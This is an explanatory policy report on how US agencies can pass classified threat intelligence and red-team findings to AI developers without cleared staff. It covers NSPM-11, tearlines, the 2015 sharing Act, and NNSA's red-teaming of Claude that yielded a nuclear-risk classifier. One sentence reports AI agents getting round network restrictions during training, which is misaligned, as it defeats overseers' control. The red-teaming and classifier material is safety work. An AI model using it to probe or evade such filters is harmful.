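# Sharing Classified Information and Red-Team Findings with AI Developers Who Lack Cleared Staff

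## What is secret, who may see it, and why AI developers need some of it

Governments hold secret information that bears on how private companies build and guard artificial intelligence (AI). An intelligence service may know who is trying to steal a model. A weapons laboratory may know which answers would help someone build a bomb, and a government testing team may know whether a particular model gives them. Developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models, could act on this information if they had it. But most of their engineers hold no security clearance, and many are foreign nationals, who ordinarily cannot get a full clearance from the country that holds the secrets. The United States developed its rules for sharing such information around government offices and defence contractors, and they fit AI companies badly.

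In distillation, someone queries a model repeatedly and uses the answers to build a rival that imitates it. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that the White House accused China in April 2026 of "industrial-scale" distillation attacks on American systems. Suppose an agency learns from an intercepted message which customer accounts at a developer belong to such an operation. The engineer who runs the developer's abuse detection could close those accounts within the hour, but she has no clearance, and the message is classified because anyone who knows its contents can work out whose communications the agency reads. The agency is not allowed to show her the message. If the account names come only from the message, the agency is not allowed to give her those either, unless an official with the right authority first decides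 that they can be released at a lower classification or none.

### Levels and conditions of access

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, sets the general rules for classifying information. It defines three levels by the harm to national security that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. The information must also fall under one of the order's listed subjects, such as intelligence sources and methods, and the government must own it, control it, or have produced or commissioned it.

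The ownership condition keeps most of a developer's own work outside the classification system. Findings from its engineers' tests of their own model on their own computers do not become classified merely because they are dangerous. Nuclear-weapons information is the exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, it is Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Controlled unclassified information sits below the classified levels. A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect it, but a person can handle it without a clearance.

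Officials may also classify a collection of individually harmless items if together they reveal something that no single item does. A test for an AI model could therefore be secret even if every question came from open textbooks, because the selection of questions shows which steps of a weapons project the government considers hardest.

A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (which is what "cleared" means), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a finding within the executive branch that the recipient requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A Top Secret clearance is therefore not enough by itself. The definition is particularly awkward for AI companies, because an engineer who hardens a commercial chatbot is working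 for her employer, and an agency that wants to brief her must be able to say which government function she is assisting.

An emergency exception lets an agency head authorise disclosure to people who are not otherwise eligible, to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must disclose as little information as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. An ongoing theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) might qualify, but the slow repair of a safeguard would be hard to fit under the exception.

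The person's employer also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company itself may have access to classified information. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company, which cannot apply on its own, and the government examines who owns and controls it. Classified material also needs an approved room for reading and discussion, approved storage, and an approved network if it is to be sent or stored electronically.

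One missing approval is enough to stop a transfer, as with the list of distillation accounts. If the engineer has a clearance but her employer has none, she can at best read the list on government premises, and she cannot take it with her. (Some government programmes brief private-sector staff this way.) If the company has a facility clearance but no approved network, she cannot load the list into the abuse-detection system, which runs on ordinary commercial servers. Doing so would be spillage, which means that classified information has reached a system or person not approved for it. If the company and the room are approved but she is not cleared, she cannot see the list.

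Her own notes would not solve the problem, because anyone who paraphrases classified information or restates it in a new form has to carry the classification over. This rule causes more difficulty for AI developers than for most contractors. Developers usually fix a flaw in a model by changing the model, its filters or its training data. A filter whose rules restate classified information is itself classified, but the product it has to protect is open to the public.

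Several companies already have some of what they need to receive classified information. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on national-security AI records that in May 2026 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their products on its classified networks. Such work generally requires some cleared staff, but it does not give them a need-to-know for intelligence about their employer's attackers. An agency would have to determine that separately.

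### Four kinds of information

Developers need four kinds of information from government, which differ in why they are secret and in who at the company has to act on them.

**Intelligence on attackers** covers who is targeting a developer and how. President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage among the methods that foreign competitors had used to collect American scientific knowledge. Within the company, network defenders need technical traces of an intrusion, the team that polices customer accounts needs the signs of distillation, and whoever screens new hires or investors needs names. Often the sensitive part is how an agency learned a fact, so the fact itself may be safe to release if the agency can separate it from its source.

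**Knowledge of weapons hazards** is harder to separate in this way, because the fact itself is dangerous. This knowledge covers which methods, or which combinations of public facts, would get a weapons programme past a difficult step. The people who must act on it are the engineers who filter training data, train the model to refuse, or build classifiers (smaller models that screen questions and answers), and the in-house scientists who advise them. A description vague enough to release may be too vague for them to use. An engineer who hears only that "certain nuclear topics" are a concern can either block the whole field, including help with students' homework, or guess which topics are meant.

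**Results of government tests** show how a particular model performed. Executives deciding whether to release the model can work with a verdict and some idea of how serious any failure is. The engineers who have to fix the model need to know which requests got through and what it answered. In a test of weapons knowledge, those transcripts may contain the information the government is protecting, so an agency may tell a developer that its model failed but give the engineers nothing to work on.

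**Tests and thresholds** are the questions, the scoring methods and the level of performance at which the government treats a model as dangerous. A developer's evaluation team would like to run the tests during training, months before release, and the people who plan releases would like to know the threshold. One reason to keep the questions secret is that they may be hazardous in themselves. Another is that a developer that has the questions can train its model on them, deliberately or accidentally, and a good score then means little. Clearing the developer's engineers does not remove this second reason. This category includes the classified cyber tests that President Donald Trump ordered in June 2026 in Executive Order 14409.

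### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024 (NSM-25) divided model testing into unclassified and classified work. The AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards institute, was to lead voluntary unclassified testing for cyber, biological, chemical and other risks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, also had 120 days to seek a capability to test for nuclear and radiological risks, including through tests that used Restricted Data. The department was then to complete its initial evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it. For chemical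 and biological threats, the White House asked for a roadmap towards classified tests and a pilot project at the Department of Energy.

NSM-25 also provided a way for test results to reach developers. Agencies had to give the institute their results within 30 days, so far as the protections for classified and controlled information allowed. If the institute or another agency found that someone could use a model to do significant harm to public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending remedies. But the testing provisions set out no procedure for turning a secret result into something an uncleared engineer could use.

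Trump replaced all this on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance, so the presidential instruction to carry findings back to developers lapsed too. Its own provision on helping developers is section 4(c). That section gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. A partnership may include:

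- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises (red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it do what its developer wants it not to do);
- assistance with vetting personnel;
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

The officials *shall* develop partnerships, which *may* include these things, so an agency could meet the deadline with a research agreement and share no intelligence. Companies don't have to take part, and they can't sue for access because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights. It also leaves existing law in place, so an engineer still needs the same eligibility, signed agreement and need-to-know as she did before June. The most likely legal effect is on need-to-know. Now that a president has directed agencies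 to help secure private models, an agency can more easily describe a developer's security work as assistance to a function of government. This is an inference, since section 4(c) does not mention need-to-know.

The section covers the four kinds of information unevenly. Its stated aim is to protect AI technology, which suggests sharing intelligence on attackers. It does not mention weapons hazards or test results, although a joint red-team exercise could convey both. Another section directs NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to develop standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", so it is unclear how much of them a developer will see. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, and the annex may address sharing in ways that outsiders cannot check.

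A procurement dispute could also disrupt intelligence sharing. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or materially alter a system that American forces depend on. If a developer receives intelligence under a contract and loses that contract, its access is uncertain until the agency grants an exception. Exceptions can last up to a year, and the permitted grounds include threat-intelligence sharing and test arrangements. The Pentagon has already designated one developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax limits on military use of its models, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*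 (2026).

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz compare the old memorandum with the new one. Nguyen, who was NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, says the government cannot build frontier models itself, and he lists threat-intelligence sharing among the incentives that give it some influence over the firms that can. If he is right, a developer's standing with the administration may affect how much it learns about its attackers. He also contrasts Biden's reliance on NIST with a new approach that brings testing in-house, but he overstates the difference, because NSM-25 had already assigned classified cyber tests to NSA and nuclear ones to NNSA. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy as a whole. The clearest loss for information-sharing is that the new memorandum drops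 the written duty to report findings back to the developer.

Section 4(c) resembles an option that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, had described a year earlier. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to improve developers' security. The purely voluntary one included intelligence-sharing and wider access to government personnel vetting and penetration testing, in which government specialists try to break into a company's systems with its consent. The researchers rated this option low for both the security it would achieve and likely compliance, and rated legally enforced standards high on both. The voluntary option's advantage was that it placed no burden on firms. The researchers based these judgements on interviews and seven compliance regimes, most of them in other industries. The ratings concern the security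 of the industry as a whole, so they do not show that a timely warning is of little use to a developer that wants one.

### The agencies involved and what they have done

The agencies' names changed during 2026. In late September, Trump ordered departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order is Executive Order 14434, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The new names do not change the security rules.

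Section 4(c) tells NSA's director to work through the agency's AI Security Center, which is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA (2025) said the center was founded in 2023 and described it as a gateway for outsiders who want to work with the agency on weaknesses in AI systems. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page places it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers free security services to any company that has Defense Department contracts or access to the department's non-public information. Those services help explain the comparison with defence contractors in section 4(c). The eight companies with agreements for classified networks presumably qualify for the services already, so the memorandum matters more for a developer with no defence business.

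NIST's testing body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes it as industry's main point of contact for testing and the lead on unclassified evaluations, in coordination with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies. The page lists no duty like the 2024 instruction to bring other agencies' findings to the developer. Section 4(c) does not name the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, so CAISSI, the body developers know best, has no assigned part in the partnerships. NNSA keeps its name and is covered by the section through the Secretary of Energy.

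The 120 days ran out on 3 October 2026. The official announcements around that date name no company as a section 4(c) partner. There may still be one, since both agencies and companies can have reasons to keep such an arrangement quiet. In late August NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of many conversations with frontier companies, but Defense One noted that he identified none of them. He was also discussing NSA's wish for access to "all the models", which concerns what developers give the government rather than what it shares with them.

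The agency was also reorganizing as the deadline approached. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency's head had given staff 30 days from early September to replace the existing directorates with five centres, one of them for AI. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which housed the office that developers were supposed to approach.

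On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, among others. It is led by Jay Clayton, who, as Director of National Intelligence, is one of the four officials responsible for the partnerships under section 4(c). The force has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, had no visible role in the project. A developer with a question about secret information now has CAISSI for testing and NSA's centre for security. The force is a temporary body above both, and its recommendations are due around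 the start of February 2027.

The clearest product since the deadline is public guidance, which NSA (2026) announced on 20 October and wrote with CAISSI, CISA and others. It covers incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent while a developer is training or testing them, for example by getting round network restrictions. Engineers of any nationality can read the ten practices it sets out. NSA addressed the guidance to all organisations that use the technology and did not present it as the work of a section 4(c) partnership.

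In December information moved the other way, when leading AI companies told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. NSA urged the agencies that run national security systems to strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, which also reported the disclosures. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had been briefed and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Neither report describes the material as classified. Companies often withhold details of a security flaw until others have had time to repair it, which requires no clearance.

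## Rewriting threat intelligence so that uncleared staff can use it

When an agency cannot clear a developer's staff, it can remove from a classified report whatever would show how it learned the facts, then send the rest at a lower classification or unclassified. American agencies already do this for local police and emergency services, under rules that would also govern a warning to an AI company. However, the details a security team most wants are often the ones that point to the source.

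### From a secret report to a usable warning

The work has five steps:

1. The agency finds out what the recipient would have to do differently. A security team can search its logs, close an account, change who may copy a file or question its staff. A fact that leads to no such action can stay out of the warning.
2. The writer separates the facts that support the action from those that show how the agency learned them. A fact that fifty people know points to nobody in particular, but a fact that only three people know points to those three.
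3. The agency that produced the report approves the new text and its lower marking. Another agency that merely holds a copy cannot do this.
4. An agency that the developer already deals with delivers the warning and names a contact for questions.
5. The developer reports what it found, including when it found nothing.

Mitch and colleagues sketch how this could work for a phishing campaign against AI companies. Intelligence officers write the warning and send it to one lead agency, which passes it to the companies' security teams. The teams look for the signs described in the warning and report back. The lead agency then combines and anonymises their answers for the intelligence agencies. Only the companies that found something receive further details, which keeps the most sensitive material away from companies that have no use for it.

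### Who may approve the new text

Four procedures can put intelligence in front of someone who could not read the original report.

| Procedure | What it does | Who authorises it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tearline | Gives the substance of a report in a separate passage, while the full report keeps its classification | The agency that produced the report |
| Downgrading | Moves the information itself to a lower level, such as from Top Secret to Secret | The official who classified it, a successor or supervisor with classification authority, or an official with written delegated authority |
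| Declassification | Ends the classification of the information | The same officials as for downgrading |
| Duty to warn | Requires a warning to the intended victim of a killing, serious injury or kidnapping | Senior officers of the agency that acquired the information |

A tearline is a portion of an intelligence report that leaves out sources, methods and other operational details. The name comes from paper reports, which had a line showing where an officer could tear off the lower part to share. Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, has set the rules since 2012. Under the directive, agencies should generally issue a tearline with any report that contains threat information, but the tearline needs a lower classification only "when possible". A Top Secret report can therefore have a Secret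 tearline, which an uncleared engineer still cannot read.

The directive is stricter about unevaluated reports of domestic threats. If such a report identifies a specific American target or a method of attack, the agency has to issue an unclassified tearline with it and indicate how credible the source is. However, agencies may leave counterintelligence information out of any tearline. A report that a foreign service is recruiting inside an American developer could fall under both provisions. The agency could then leave the espionage out of the unclassified tearline, even though that is the part the developer needs.

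When a report arrives without a suitable tearline, an agency can request one from the originator, explaining who will receive it and why. The originator generally has seven calendar days to answer a routine request. For an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure, the limit is 24 hours. The requester may propose wording, which helps because an officer who deals with a developer every week knows what its engineers can search for. Only the originator can approve that wording. If the originator refuses, it must give reasons, and the requester can appeal to the head of the originating agency. If the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the matter to the Director of National Intelligence.

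The directive gives developers no direct role in this process. An agency has to make the request for them, and a developer will rarely know that a report exists.

Downgrading and declassification, by contrast, change the status of the information wherever it appears. Executive Order 13526 gives this power to the officials in the table and, for intelligence, to the Director of National Intelligence, who must first consult the head of the originating agency. These procedures suit facts that many companies need at once, such as the habits of a hacking group, while a tearline is better for a fact that matters to one company.

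Better drafting at the start would reduce the need for rewriting. ODNI's *ICD 710*, the directive on markings, already requires originators to use the lowest appropriate classification. ODNI's *ICD 208* calls for guidance on describing sources at several classification levels, so that more people can read a report.

ODNI's Directive 191, *Duty to Warn*, applies only to credible and specific threats of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping, so it does not cover an impending theft of a developer's model. Soon after the directive was published, emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks* (2015) raised the question of hacking. Under the directive's definitions, a cyberattack counts only if it threatens one of those three harms.

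The directive could still apply if a foreign service threatened to hurt an engineer who refused to cooperate. The agency would then have to warn the engineer, regardless of citizenship, or those responsible for protecting them. One senior officer confirms that the threat is credible and specific, and a different one should decide whether to waive the duty. That second officer may waive it if a warning would endanger sources or methods. If the agency gives the warning, it prepares an unclassified tearline where possible and consults the FBI about delivery inside the United States.

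### An invented case of weight theft

The following reports are invented. Suppose that an intelligence agency holds this one:

> SECRET (invented). A source with access to the foreign service's technology section reports that the service is recruiting inside Developer X to steal model weights. Since November, an officer calling himself Daniel Reyes has used a professional networking site to offer three engineers paid work advising an investment fund. All three are on the team that runs X's models for customers, and one has shown interest. On 3 March, four officers of the service agreed that this engineer should copy the weights in small pieces through an internal debugging tool.

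With this report, X's security team could search the debugging tool's logs, restrict its use and look for the engineer who has been talking to Reyes. But an uncleared team cannot read the report. Even a cleared manager could not enter the secret details into a log search on X's ordinary servers, since that would be spillage. The agency also worries that if the report leaked, the foreign service would need to investigate only four officers and whoever they had told.

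An official who thinks only about that risk might release this:

> UNCLASSIFIED (invented). Foreign intelligence services may try to recruit employees of American AI companies to obtain sensitive technology. Companies should remain alert to insider threats.

X could add the warning to its staff training, but it would not know which team to protect, which months of logs to examine or which kind of approach to ask employees about. It might reasonably do nothing, since any competent security team already assumes this threat exists.

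A version written around X's next steps could read:

> UNCLASSIFIED (invented). A foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit staff who run Developer X's models for customers, in order to steal model weights. Since November, a person calling himself Daniel Reyes has contacted staff through a professional networking site, offering paid advice to an investment fund. The source is potentially credible. Review every route this team can use to copy weights, checking for transfers since November, including small repeated ones. Ask staff whether they have had similar offers. Send your results to the contact below, even if you find nothing.

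The security team can now choose the right logs and the right period, and it can ask the whole team about Reyes without accusing anyone. The false name is fairly safe to include because three engineers saw it, and any of them could have reported it. The rewrite omits the debugging tool because only the officers involved in the plan knew about it. X will still examine the tool, since it is one of the ways the team can copy weights, but the search might take days when the full report would have cut it to an hour. A cautious originator might also remove "small repeated transfers", and X could then miss the pattern that matters.

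The engineer's interest in the offer is missing too. Few people know about that either, and mentioning it could start a hunt for a suspect before the FBI has decided how to investigate.

X's response could expose the source even if the warning's text did not. If X disabled only the debugging tool the morning after the warning arrived, the foreign service might work out that someone had disclosed the plan. X would do better to tighten all the routes together, and a warning that covers all of them encourages X to do so.

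The same approach can work for subjects other than espionage. NNSA, for example, drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators for developers' safeguards. If no safe wording exists, an agency may still be able to brief a few people under temporary access. Marking a document unclassified does not settle every question about releasing it to foreign nationals.

### The 2015 Act and its repeated expiry

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers one part of this work, the sharing of "cyber threat indicators". These are technical details that describe or identify a threat, such as an internet address that malicious software contacts or a way of defeating a security control. The Act's section in the U.S. Code, *Sharing of information by the Federal Government*, requires the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense to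 jointly issue procedures for timely sharing. Under these procedures, classified indicators go to company representatives with appropriate clearances, and indicators that officials can declassify go to companies in unclassified form.

The Act makes all of this subject to the protection of classified information, sources and methods. Officials must therefore have a procedure, but they need not declassify any particular indicator, and the Act sets no specific time limit for "timely". In the invented case, the method of copying weights would probably count as an indicator. The offer of paid advice fits less well, because the Act is about threats to information systems.

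The better-known half of the Act protects companies that share information. It shields them from some lawsuits, gives them an antitrust exemption and exempts what they submit from disclosure under public-records laws. These protections matter to a developer mostly at the fifth step, when it reports its findings to the government. They also cover exchanges of threat information between companies. The tearline directive rests on older authorities, so agencies could keep issuing tearlines if the Act expired. However, a developer's lawyers might then be slower to approve a reply.

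The Act has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) reports that Congress made the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry date. A stopgap funding law in September moved the deadline again. On 4 December 2026 the Act was in force and due to expire on 11 December.

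A longer renewal depended on the annual defence bill. Section 1706 of the House version would extend the Act through 2035 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, 2026). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has insisted that any long renewal also bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 3 December Senate leaders were still negotiating a package to carry government funding and possibly the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Negotiators were also discussing a stopgap into late March (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, 2026). Each short extension of the Act so far has come in a funding bill, so another is possible even if the defence bill fails.

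The gaps seem to have done little harm. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the 2025 lapse had a limited effect on sharing. Bureaucracy Times reported that Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, has not seen much change without a long-term extension. The 35 business associations lobbying for renewal argue that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty. A six-week gap is a weak test of that claim because companies could expect Congress to restore the protections.

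### What auditors have counted

The Act also calls for official reports on how well the system works. The U.S. Code lists their contents, including an evaluation of real-time sharing, an assessment of whether officials classified indicators properly, and a count of the security clearances authorised for sharing. This information would help show whether agencies classify too much, but the audits that attracted attention were about a different problem.

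CISA distributes machine-readable threat indicators through a feed called Automated Indicator Sharing. In September 2020 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that in 2017 and 2018 the feed had gained participants and volume, but the quality of its information had improved little. In September 2024 the inspector general found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022.

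Those audits are poor evidence about tearlines, because a feed can carry millions of addresses that companies could have bought elsewhere, while a single tearline could prevent a theft. But they do show that a legal framework and a working channel are not enough to keep useful information moving. There appears to be no published figure for how long agencies take to turn a classified report into an unclassified warning, so outsiders cannot tell whether they meet the seven-day and 24-hour limits.

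The limited evidence from recipients is unfavourable. In a 2019 survey of security practitioners in North America and Britain, cited by Mitch and colleagues, only 15 to 18 per cent named a government programme as their primary source of threat information. Government information can still be valuable as a secondary source, particularly if nobody else can supply it. The researchers' own interviewees complained that it was sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that there were too many agencies to deal with. One industry expert wanted fewer technical details that companies can collect themselves and more assessments to guide executives. For an AI company, such an assessment might cover whether a particular government is making a serious effort to obtain model weights.

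The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, covered AI and cybersecurity in a report dated 20 November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times, experts consulted by the GAO attributed much of companies' reluctance to share information about AI tools to uncertainty about liability. They also wanted the 2015 Act renewed for the long term. The GAO noted that the Act predates generative AI, which makes AI-specific threats hard to report under it. These are expert opinions, and they concern what companies tell the government more than what the government tells them.

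### Defence contractors and the new channels

The nearest precedent for a service to AI developers is the unclassified work that NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center does with defence contractors. Mitch and colleagues list threat intelligence, penetration testing and security guidance among its free services. One of the center's services filters the lookups that computers make when they connect to a website and blocks domains that NSA or its commercial partner considers malicious. Contractors need hardly any explanation to use it, and they get the protection without learning how anyone identified the domains.

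The Pentagon runs a parallel exchange for the same industry, with classified and unclassified tracks. The indicators it sends to contractors do not identify the company that reported them, so a contractor can report an intrusion without revealing it to competitors. The exchange also offers contractors free analysis of malicious software, which gives them a practical reason to report.

Contractors are easier to share intelligence with than AI developers, though. They hold the Pentagon's information, so the government has a reason to protect their networks, and many employ cleared staff who can tell an agency which details matter. A filter for malicious domains would help protect a developer from ordinary hacking, but it could not reveal an engineer's conversations with a recruiter. NSA does not publish enough to show how often its intelligence has prevented an intrusion.

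AI developers gained several information-sharing channels of their own from 2025 onwards. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents and weaknesses. Companies send unclassified reports to CISA, which analyses and anonymises them before informing others. In March the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. In July the White House proposed a dedicated AI information-sharing centre. The NSPM-11 partnerships come closer to being a channel for secret intelligence about foreign theft, which is not the main purpose of the other three.

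The largest new channel carries information about software flaws. Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for vulnerabilities, checks the findings and helps distribute fixes. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026 and that participation is voluntary.

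Gold Eagle could help Developer X if thieves planned to enter through a flaw in its software. An agency could describe the flaw and the fix without revealing who planned to exploit it. But the order gives the clearinghouse no role in warning a company about a recruiter or a suspicious investor. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. An agency would want to know both before sending it anything derived from intelligence. Industry groups told Congress that the programme depends on the 2015 Act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), so Gold Eagle faces the same December deadline.

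### Late and vague warnings against the risk to a source

Companies object that rewritten warnings arrive too late or contain too little detail. Agencies reply that one careless date or phrase can expose a source. A foreign intelligence service may then imprison or kill a human source, or can stop using an intercepted channel within a day. Either way, the agency loses every later warning the source would have provided, including warnings for the same developer.

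The agencies are right about the size of that loss, but they also have an incentive to be more cautious than the risk warrants. An official who releases a detail that exposes a source will face an inquiry, but will probably hear nothing after removing a useful detail, because the developer does not know what the original report contained. The appeals process corrects this only if another agency has seen the report and cares enough about the developer to argue.

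Much of the vagueness is unrelated to protecting sources. In the invented case, the official who wrote the bland warning may not have known that X keeps separate logs for each team or that it can search them back to November. X could explain this in advance, without discussing any secrets, by giving NSA or the FBI a list of the records it keeps and the controls it can change. Mitch and colleagues recommend starting with this kind of dialogue about what companies need. The agency could then build the warning around an action chosen from the list, making it more useful without revealing more about the source.

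Delay is harder to fix, and how much it matters depends on the threat. Recruiting an engineer as a spy can take months, so a warning that takes a week to clear may still arrive in time. But someone who already has access might copy a model's weights in hours, so the 24-hour limit for urgent requests is too long, and the 24 hours begin only once an agency realises that the developer needs to know.

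## Testing a model in a classified system and returning usable results

For weapons hazards, an agency often has no report to rewrite, because nobody knows whether a model would help a weapons programme until specialists have questioned it. In nuclear work, the questions can be classified too. A weapons physicist may need to mention a classified detail to see how the model responds, and typing it into a public chatbot would send it to commercial servers, which is spillage. The model's answer might also include a figure that she knows from classified work, and telling the company that the figure was right would give the secret away. The agency therefore brings the model into a classified system, tests it there, and then decides what it can tell the developer.

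The fullest public account of this procedure concerns NNSA, the nuclear-weapons agency, and Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that, after a year of secret testing, it and NNSA had developed a classifier that runs on the company's ordinary commercial traffic.

### From secret tests to a commercial filter

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment that April, and Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, to prepare the model for government use. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before. By then NNSA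 was also due to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months after the testing of Claude 3 Sonnet began.

For about a year, NNSA staff tried to get Claude to help develop nuclear weapons. They then used what they learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate a conversation about building a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to receive it, but does not name the level. The list was probably unclassified, perhaps with limits on handling, since Anthropic used it to build a filter for commercial servers.

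NNSA could share its results more easily than an agency passing on someone else's intelligence. It had run the tests itself, and it belongs to the department with the main authority over Restricted Data, so it did not need a separate originating agency to approve the wording.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier with synthetic prompts, which are invented test messages. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some benign. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the labels the prompts should have had, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. They used more than 300 prompts,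 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

By the announcement, 16 months after the first tests, the classifier was monitoring some of Claude's traffic. Anthropic called it an experimental addition to its safeguards.

### What each side received

| Material | Who had it first | What the other side received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models | Anthropic | Use of the models in the Top Secret environment |
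| Users' conversations | Anthropic | Nothing |
| Synthetic prompts and the classifier's scores | Anthropic | The results, for checking |
| Classified nuclear knowledge | NNSA | Nothing |
| Findings from the red-teaming | NNSA | High-level metrics and guidance |
| Risk indicators and example prompts | NNSA | Versions that the company could use |
| Judgements on the classifier's scores | NNSA | Feedback after each round |

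The entry on findings comes from the Opus 4.6 card, which states that NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not publish them. An engineer could not use such metrics to find the fault. To remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, for instance, she would need to know which passages had taught the model something useful, and NNSA withholds that kind of detail.

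A developer using a classifier does not need to know what is wrong inside the model. The classifier judges the conversation, so it can work with any version of Claude, and Anthropic did not have to wait for a new list of indicators from NNSA each time it released a model. The list can still go out of date, because tests on Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet cannot show which parts of a weapons project a much stronger model would make easier. NNSA would have to test the stronger model and revise the list.

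The arrangement also means that a company's computers hold a classifier reflecting some of NNSA's judgement. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that attackers who find a weapons laboratory too well defended will try its less secure partners. He is writing about shared research data, but the same risk applies to a classifier. A thief could use it to score thousands of questions and work out which subjects NNSA considers most revealing. NNSA presumably weighed that risk when it approved the list. Each additional developer that receives the list gives a thief another possible target.

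### What the test figures show

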